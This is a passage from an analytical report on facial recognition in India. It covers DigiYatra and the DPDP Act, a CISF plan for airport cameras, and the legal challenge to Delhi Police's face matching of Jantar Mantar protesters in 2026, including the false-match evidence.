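- confusion over who is liable for harm
- secrecy about how a system works

The paper also describes a conflict between accuracy and privacy. It calls access to a pan-India database of faces "essential" for a robust system because India's population is so varied, but such a database would be a serious privacy risk.

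Its list of risks to rights includes reusing people's facial images for purposes they never agreed to, the loss of anonymity, and the use of the technology to suppress protest. People who never enrol are also at risk, because if an agency adds their photographs from another government database to the set it searches, the software may mistake someone else for them. This risk is the most relevant to police searches of driving licences and voter IDs, but the annex headings in a later version, NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2024), no longer include it.

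NITI Aayog recommended that DigiYatra keep the manual route permanently, set a retention period for each kind of data, and have adults consent for themselves rather than through a "head of the family". It also recommended independent audits, a complaints system with a right of appeal, and written rules for sharing data with other agencies. For public systems in general, it called for a data protection law that also binds the police, compliance with the *Puttaswamy* test, ethics committees that report every year, human review of doubtful matches, and published error rates for different groups of people.

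According to MediaNama, the Internet Freedom Foundation objected that the paper failed to address the threats from police use. The paper does describe those threats, but its remedies do not adequately address them. Its starting principle is that facial recognition should be voluntary and "at no time" mandatory. No police search of suspects could meet that standard, yet the paper does not say whether such searches should stop. It also exempts urgent surveillance from its transparency rule, including surveillance to "diffuse a law-and-order situation", a description police could easily apply to a protest.

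The government and the foundation have followed the advice only in part. The manual route remains, and the foundation's 2024 policy lists a retention period for each kind of data and provides for one full audit and two smaller ones a year. The policy gives an email address for complaints but no route of appeal, and it contains no error rates. Delhi Police has not published error rates either. NITI Aayog's largest recommendation was a data protection law. Parliament passed one, the DPDP Act, in 2023, but it gives the state wide exemptions.

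### What the DPDP Act changes, and when

The DPDP Act covers face images and templates when they are digital data about an identifiable person. Under section 6, consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and given through a clear action. An airport that enrolled passengers without telling them would fail this standard. People can withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and under section 8 the organisation must then erase their data unless another law requires it to keep the data. The Act has no special category for biometrics, so face data gets the same protection as an email address.

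The exemptions matter more for policing. Section 17(1)(c) removes the duties of notice, consent and erasure, and the person's rights of access and correction, when an organisation processes data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence. The duty to keep the data secure remains. Section 17(2)(a) allows the central government to exempt whole agencies from the Act on grounds such as security of the state or public order. Even without an exemption, section 7 lets the state process data without consent to perform a function under existing law. The first part of the *Puttaswamy* test also depends on whether police have such a function.

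Most of this was not yet in force in December 2026. The government notified the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules in November 2025, with a timetable in three stages. The provisions that set up the Data Protection Board took effect at once, as did an amendment that widens the RTI Act's exemption for personal information. The provisions on consent managers, companies through which people can give and withdraw consent, followed in November 2026. The duties on consent and erasure, individuals' rights, the section 17 exemptions and the Board's main powers to penalise breaches are due to take effect in May 2027.

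Until then, passengers must rely on rules made in 2011 under the Information Technology Act. These rules treat biometrics as sensitive, and NITI Aayog concluded that they bind the foundation because it is a company. They will lapse when the new duties begin.

One of the new rules may also weaken DigiYatra's best safeguard, the deletion of selfies within 24 hours. Rule 8(3) requires organisations to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year, for purposes that include the security of the state. On its face, the rule would prevent airports from deleting selfies that soon. The government could resolve the conflict with an exemption or a narrower reading of the rule.

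### Passengers compared with people scanned by police

| | DigiYatra passenger | Person scanned by police |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Required, though some passengers say airports did not ask | Not required |
| Way to avoid the scan | Use the manual queue | Stay away from the camera or officer |
| Deletion | Within 24 hours of departure, under a changeable policy | No statute sets a limit for passers-by |
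| Data rules in December 2026 | The 2011 rules for companies | The 2011 rules do not cover police |
| DPDP Act from May 2027 | Consent, access, correction and erasure | Mostly exempt when police are dealing with crime |
| RTI requests | Refused, because the foundation is outside the Act | Allowed, but police have often refused to answer |

A DigiYatra passenger is better protected than a person scanned by police, though most of the advantage comes from a policy that the ministry can rewrite. The latter must rely mainly on the Constitution and go to court to enforce it. Singh, in *Surveillance without statute*, argues that this leaves people's rights to official discretion, while Europe treats real-time surveillance of its citizens as a threat to a free society.

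### Cameras at six airports

In June 2026 the Central Industrial Security Force (CISF), the armed police force that guards India's airports, proposed installing facial recognition cameras at the Delhi, Mumbai, Bengaluru, Chennai, Hyderabad and Kolkata airports, in places such as entry and exit gates. A control centre in Delhi would check faces against government records to find fugitives and other wanted people, Biometric Update reported. The records would include those available through NATGRID, an intelligence platform that gives agencies access to data held by many ministries, including Aadhaar and driving licence records, airline passenger lists and bank information. CISF also wants to connect the centre to about 150,000 ordinary CCTV cameras at the sites CISF protects.

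In 2018 CISF had already planned to link cameras at international airports to police databases to catch fugitives and people with false papers, according to Biometric Update's *Indian security agency to deploy facial recognition system for international flights*. Officials say the new data fusion centre would speed up both responses to threats and identity checks for passengers (New Kerala's *CISF Plans Data Fusion Centre to Integrate Airport Surveillance Across India* (2026)). The security argument is stronger, since DigiYatra already offers faster checks and cannot spot a fugitive who uses the manual queue.

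The CISF cameras would try to identify everyone in view, so false matches would be far more common than at a DigiYatra gate. At a hypothetical airport with 100,000 passengers a day, a watchlist of 10,000 faces and software that falsely matches one pair in a million, each unlisted passenger would have about a 1% chance of triggering a false alert. That would produce roughly 1,000 false alerts a day. The usual error at a DigiYatra gate is a missed match, which sends an honest passenger to a member of staff. At the CISF cameras, the usual error would be a false match, which could lead officers to stop an innocent person as a suspect.

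DigiYatra and the CISF cameras differ just as much in law. DigiYatra relies on consent, but passengers would be unable to opt out of the CISF cameras, and those who avoid DigiYatra to keep their faces out of such systems would still walk past them. CISF could cite its statutory duty to protect airports, and would probably fall within the DPDP Act's exemptions once they are in force. Under *Puttaswamy*, it would still have to show that this general duty is a sufficient "law" to authorise scanning every traveller, and that the scanning is proportionate.

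In June 2026 CISF's proposal was before the home ministry and installation had not begun. CISF had not yet specified details of the system, according to The Wire's *CISF proposes facial recognition grid linked to national security database*. Its director general said the ministries concerned were considering the proposal (Asianet Newsable's *CISF proposes data fusion centre with facial recognition for airports*). There has been no public sign since then that the government has approved it.

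## The Jantar Mantar protests and the Supreme Court case of 2026

In May 2026 the authorities voided the results of NEET, India's national entrance exam for medical students, because the question paper had probably leaked. About 2.2 million people had competed for some 130,000 places. Around the same time, the Chief Justice of India, Surya Kant, compared unemployed young people to cockroaches. In response, a satirical group named itself the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), a play on the name of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes how the exam scandal turned the group into a protest movement.

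The CJP and student groups began a sit-in at Jantar Mantar around 20 June. They wanted the education minister to resign and the government to overhaul the agency that runs the exam. The sit-in lasted 36 days, according to BOOM's *Smile, You're At A Protest*, and the minister had resigned by 28 July. When protesters marched towards Parliament on 20 July, police used tear gas, pellet guns and bamboo sticks. The police say the march was illegal and deny using excessive force. Their lawyer, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, told the Supreme Court that 200 officers were injured, LiveLaw (2026) reported.

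Delhi Police also compared faces at the site with its criminal records and reported 2,873 matches. A member of Parliament has asked the Supreme Court to declare this use of facial recognition unconstitutional.

### The equipment at the site

Police sources confirmed part of the system to the PTI news agency, saying the force had installed four facial recognition units at the main entry and exit points, according to The Pioneer's *Delhi Police deploy facial recognition system at Jantar Mantar* (2026). The units compare faces with the Delhi Police database in real time and alert officers to a match. The sources said the police were looking for wanted criminals, absconders and "history-sheeters" (people the police keep on file as habitual offenders) who might "infiltrate the protest", not ordinary protesters.

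Most of what is known about the other equipment comes from journalists and from the Supreme Court petition.

| Equipment | Reported use | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Four fixed units | Live face matching at entry and exit points | Police sources |
| Ikshana, a police van | Eight cameras on a mast, live face matching, number-plate reading, crowd density estimates | Journalists and the petition |
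| AjnaLens smart glasses | Live face matching by officers in the crowd | The petition |
| Drones, a tower, body cameras, police photographers | Filming the crowd | Journalists and the petition |
| Abhigyan, a mobile app developed by the NCRB | Checking fingerprints against a national database, without an arrest | BOOM and the petition |

The evidence on the glasses is the weakest. The petition includes records of Delhi Police buying AjnaLens glasses, but the purchase does not prove that officers used them to match faces at Jantar Mantar. Inzamam and Kar report that at least one officer wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses, a different product. Pahwa writes in *Protest Surveillance* that it is unclear what the glasses at the site could do.

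The police searched recorded video as well as live feeds. Tripathi and Jain report that the police said they would use footage from the city's AI-enabled cameras to identify people involved in the violence, and check it against criminal databases before making arrests. The live search is harder to justify because it processes the faces of people who have done nothing except walk in.

### Rahim's petition

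A. A. Rahim, who represents Kerala in the upper house for the Communist Party of India (Marxist), filed public interest litigation (PIL), a case on behalf of the public, on 28 July. *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (Rahim, 2026) relies mainly on the first requirement of the *Puttaswamy* test. Rahim argues that no statute allows Delhi Police to collect the biometrics of people at a peaceful assembly. The force's standing orders on protests do not mention facial recognition, and he says they would not count as "law" even if they did. His argument resembles S.Q. Masood's in Hyderabad, but the facts are better for Rahim because a camera at an entrance scans everyone, while an officer who photographs one man on a scooter can claim to have suspected him.

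Rahim also says nobody told the protesters about the scanning, its purpose or the databases involved. There were no signs, and some officers in plain clothes filmed on their own phones. He cites a Supreme Court ruling that police must put up notices about CCTV on their premises. That ruling does not directly cover a public street, but it would be odd to require a notice for an ordinary camera in a police station and none for face matching at a protest. The police did tell the press about the four units, but only a month into the sit-in.

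No published rule sets a deadline for the police to delete the footage, face templates or match results. The petition cites an Indian Express report in which a senior officer said the police were following no retention guidelines and the footage could stay on their systems indefinitely. This is one of Rahim's better points, because the Supreme Court was strict about retention in the Aadhaar case.

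His argument about private companies is more speculative. CP Plus supplied Ikshana, and the petition says its software is part of the live monitoring. Dimension NXG makes the AjnaLens glasses. Rahim infers a "real risk" that protesters' data is open to a private company, because nobody has published an agreement on how the suppliers must handle it. The Pioneer's *SC agrees to hear plea on facial recognition at Jantar Mantar* (2026) reports that his lawyer, Menaka Guruswamy, went further in court and said that private entities "host the data". The petition offers no evidence that either company has looked at or copied the data.

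Rahim says the police could have kept order by less intrusive means, such as barricades, checks at the entrance, riot police and ordinary video. The police can fairly reply that under the Supreme Court's proportionality test an alternative must work equally well, and a barricade cannot identify a fugitive. A shorter watchlist, limited to people wanted on a warrant, might be a better alternative. The police could still have caught fugitives, with far fewer false matches.

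The last main argument is that surveillance deters people from protesting, though nobody knows how many stayed away. Rahim says officers pushed cameras into protesters' faces and threatened to send pictures to their parents and colleges. William Tharien, a 19-year-old student, told Inzamam and Kar that he "always felt watched", but he kept coming. Feminism in India's *Watched, But Not Deterred* (2026) describes a student who hid her face mainly because she feared her conservative family would see her online. She was more worried about other people's phones than about police cameras, which weakens the argument a little. But her fear of her family also suggests that a threat to send photographs home would be effective.

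The main orders Rahim wants would require:

- Delhi Police to stop using facial recognition on peaceful assemblies until a valid law authorises it or, failing that, the authorities to assess the data protection risks before every deployment
- the authorities to disclose the databases, match threshold, operating procedures and contracts with suppliers
- the authorities and companies to delete protesters' data, except what a specific criminal investigation needs
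- the authorities to let people find out whether the system matched them, see the similarity score and seek correction or deletion
- the companies not to train their products on protesters' faces

### The Identification Act

The Identification Act of 2022 is the obvious candidate for a legal basis. It lets police take "measurements", which include photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. The Act covers more kinds of data and more people than the 1920 law it replaced, according to The Hindu's *Delhi Police’s use of facial recognition technology*.

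By Rahim's account, sections 3 and 5 apply to people convicted of or arrested for an offence, people ordered to give security for good behaviour, and people in preventive detention. Section 5 also allows a magistrate to order a person to give measurements for an investigation. Someone sitting at a protest who has not been arrested and is not under a magistrate's order is still not covered by either section.

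That reading seems right, and it counts most against the reported use of the Abhigyan app. The Act regulates taking fingerprints, so the police could hardly call it mere observation of a public place. For faces, they can reply that the Act covers the stored photographs and that they need no further power to compare a crowd with them. That reply has the same gap as the Hyderabad police affidavit, because a power to keep photographs does not clearly include a power to scan strangers.

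The petition lists two pending Supreme Court challenges to the Act, *Harshit Goel v. Union of India* (2022) and *Sahibe Alam v. Union of India* (2026). If the Court struck the Act down or narrowed it, the police could lose their authority to hold some of the photographs they search.

### The police reply

Delhi Police responded in an August affidavit, calling facial recognition a legitimate and proportionate way to keep order, prevent crime and protect life and property. According to Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*, they said the system "does not automatically capture, create, generate or maintain profiles of every individual" at the site. They said it holds data only on people accused of serious offences, not on those with, say, traffic fines, and that the NCRB holds these people's biometrics lawfully.

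The Delhi Police treat a facial recognition match as a first step. Officers must check in the field whether the person was at the protest before the police would act, according to Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest*. Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’* reports that a special investigation team would look only at matched people with records for serious offences.

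This defence is reasonable in several respects. The police had real violence to investigate, and NDTV's *Face Scan Done, Cops Now Zero In On Delhi Protesters* reports that they had footage of protesters breaking through barricades, attacking officers and damaging vehicles. A search limited to criminal records is much narrower than the search of driving licences and voter IDs that Amit Shah described after the 2020 riots. If officers do verify every match, a false one should do less harm to an innocent person.

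### Does the system capture only offenders?

Mehta told the Court that facial recognition "only captures hardened criminals". The scanning itself cannot be limited to criminals, because the software has to process every face it detects to find the ones in its database.

The claim could be true of what the police keep if the system immediately discards templates that don't match, since it would then hold no profiles of ordinary protesters. But the police also have the video, and NDTV reports that officers went through hundreds of gigabytes of it after the clashes. As long as they keep that footage, they can compute the templates again later and search them against a larger database.

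The claim about serious offences also looks doubtful. Officials said that 989 of the 2,873 people had serious criminal antecedents, according to Hindustan Times' *Murder, rape, narcotics* (2026). That leaves 1,884, or about two-thirds. Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest* gives the same number for the affidavit's residual category of other offences under the penal codes and special laws. Some of those offences may be grave, but the special investigation team would have no reason to restrict itself to matched people facing serious charges if everyone in the database faced one.

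The term "hardened" has even less support. The police linked 92 of the 2,873 people (about 3%) to more than ten cases each and classed 47 (about 2%) as history-sheeters. The affidavit does not state how many of the 2,873 have convictions and how many are only accused or named in a case.

### What 2,873 matches could mean

The police say they identified the 2,873 people between 20 and 26 July. They attributed 2,402 of the identifications to Crime Kundli, the force's own biometric database, and 471 to dossiers. As Brut points out, a match does not mean the person committed an offence at the protest.

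A match also does not mean that the person was there. Judging that requires knowing how many faces the system scanned, how many photographs it searched and how often it falsely matches two people in such conditions. Suppose 10,000 protesters with no record walked past the cameras, and the system compared each with 100,000 photographs. It would wrongly flag roughly 1,000 of them if it falsely matched one pair in a million, but only about one if it falsely matched one pair in a billion. The police total could therefore consist largely of errors or contain hardly any.

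The best evidence on the accuracy of the matches comes from jail records. Civilsdaily reports that a newspaper checked 205 of the matched people, all accused of murder, attempted murder, rape or sexual offences against children. The newspaper found that at least 25 of them (12%) were in Delhi prisons when the system placed them at Jantar Mantar. The system flagged 21 of those on a single day, 25 July.

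The true share of false matches in this group is probably higher than 12%, because the check could catch an error only if the wrongly named person was in jail. If a quarter of the people in the database on such charges were in jail that week, and they were falsely matched as often as the others, about half of the 205 matches would be wrong. If half were in jail, about a quarter would be wrong. The real proportion in jail is unknown. The result also cannot be applied to all 2,873, since people accused of murder are more likely to be in jail than people facing lesser charges. Some of the 25 may reflect bad records, such as a photograph filed under the wrong name, rather than bad matching.

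The police gave the Court the total before removing these 25 people, although a search of jail records is about the easiest verification there is. They can say that field verification would have removed them. The sources also give different dates for the 2,873. NDTV ties the figure to footage from 20 to 22 July, Open's *Delhi Police identifies 2,873 people with criminal records at student protest sites* ties it to 20 to 25 July, and the affidavit gives it for 20 to 26 July. The shortest period cannot be right, because the system flagged all 25 jailed people on or after 24 July.

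On 1 September the Supreme Court quashed the criminal cases arising from the student protests but allowed the government to proceed against the 2,873, according to Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026). A protester whom the software wrongly matched could therefore lose the protection the Court gave the others. The report about the jailed people came out three days after the ruling.

### From the courts to a committee

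Aishe Ghosh, a former student leader, challenged the surveillance in the Delhi High Court. Tripathi and Jain describe a hearing, apparently in her case, where a lawyer opposing the petition called it "luxury litigation". He said that police routinely record protests at Jantar Mantar and that hundreds of protesters film and post their own videos from there. That is a good answer to a complaint about filming, but a protester's video does not link each face to a police file. The court asked whether any standard operating procedure governs policing at protest sites and scheduled another hearing.

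On 13 August, the Supreme Court agreed to hear Rahim's petition and attached it to the other protest cases. At the next hearing, on 18 August, the judges proposed a committee to investigate what had happened. N. Hariharan, a senior advocate, objected that facial recognition raised a constitutional question, which the Court could not send to a committee. Chief Justice Kant agreed that the Court had to decide constitutional issues, but said the committee could give an opinion for the Court to examine.

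On 20 August the Court set up a committee led by R. Subhash Reddy, a retired Supreme Court judge, with two former High Court judges and two former senior police officers. The Leaflet's *Supreme Court Constitutes High-Powered Committee to Probe Police Action* lists nine subjects for inquiry, most of them about force, arrests and prohibitory orders. The fifth is the surveillance of protesters and how far it was consistent with their "constitutional rights to privacy and free assembly". This is nearly the same question Hariharan wanted to keep from the committee, although the committee's answer will not bind the judges.

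The committee could still help establish the facts by asking for the number of faces scanned, the deletion settings and the results of field verification, none of which Rahim can obtain by himself. But judges and police officers would probably need technical help to test the software, and the work has gone slowly. The committee opened its complaints portal on 14 October and had received only a few complaints by early November, when the Court let L. R. Bishnoi, a former police officer on the committee, resign and asked for reports within a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Jantar Mantar July protests* (2026). People may not know that the system matched them, so the portal is unlikely to bring in many complaints about false matches.

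On 2 December the Court extended the deadline and postponed the case to the second week of January 2027, when it expects an interim report, according to Hindustan Times' *SC extends deadline for panel report on police excesses during CJP protests* (2026). The Court has not yet ruled on whether police may use facial recognition at protests.

### What Delhi Police plans to buy

In October 2026, while the case was pending, Delhi Police was planning to buy AI-equipped riot vans and a network of facial recognition cameras, according to McConvey's *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (2026). The national cabinet had just approved a separate traffic management system for Delhi. The project costs about 17.9 billion rupees and includes 2,500 AI cameras, which privacy advocates fear will serve as surveillance infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times'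 *Delhi roads to get 2,500 AI cameras* (2026).

The police have also kept using the technology. For a trade fair that opened in November, they planned nearly 1,000 CCTV cameras and five control rooms, with facial recognition at the venue (Rawat, 2026, *AI-powered facial recognition cameras, 5,000 personnel to secure Delhi trade fair*). Rahim's proposed ban covers only peaceful public assemblies, so even if he wins it, the police could still scan visitors to a trade fair but would have to switch the same cameras off when a protest began.
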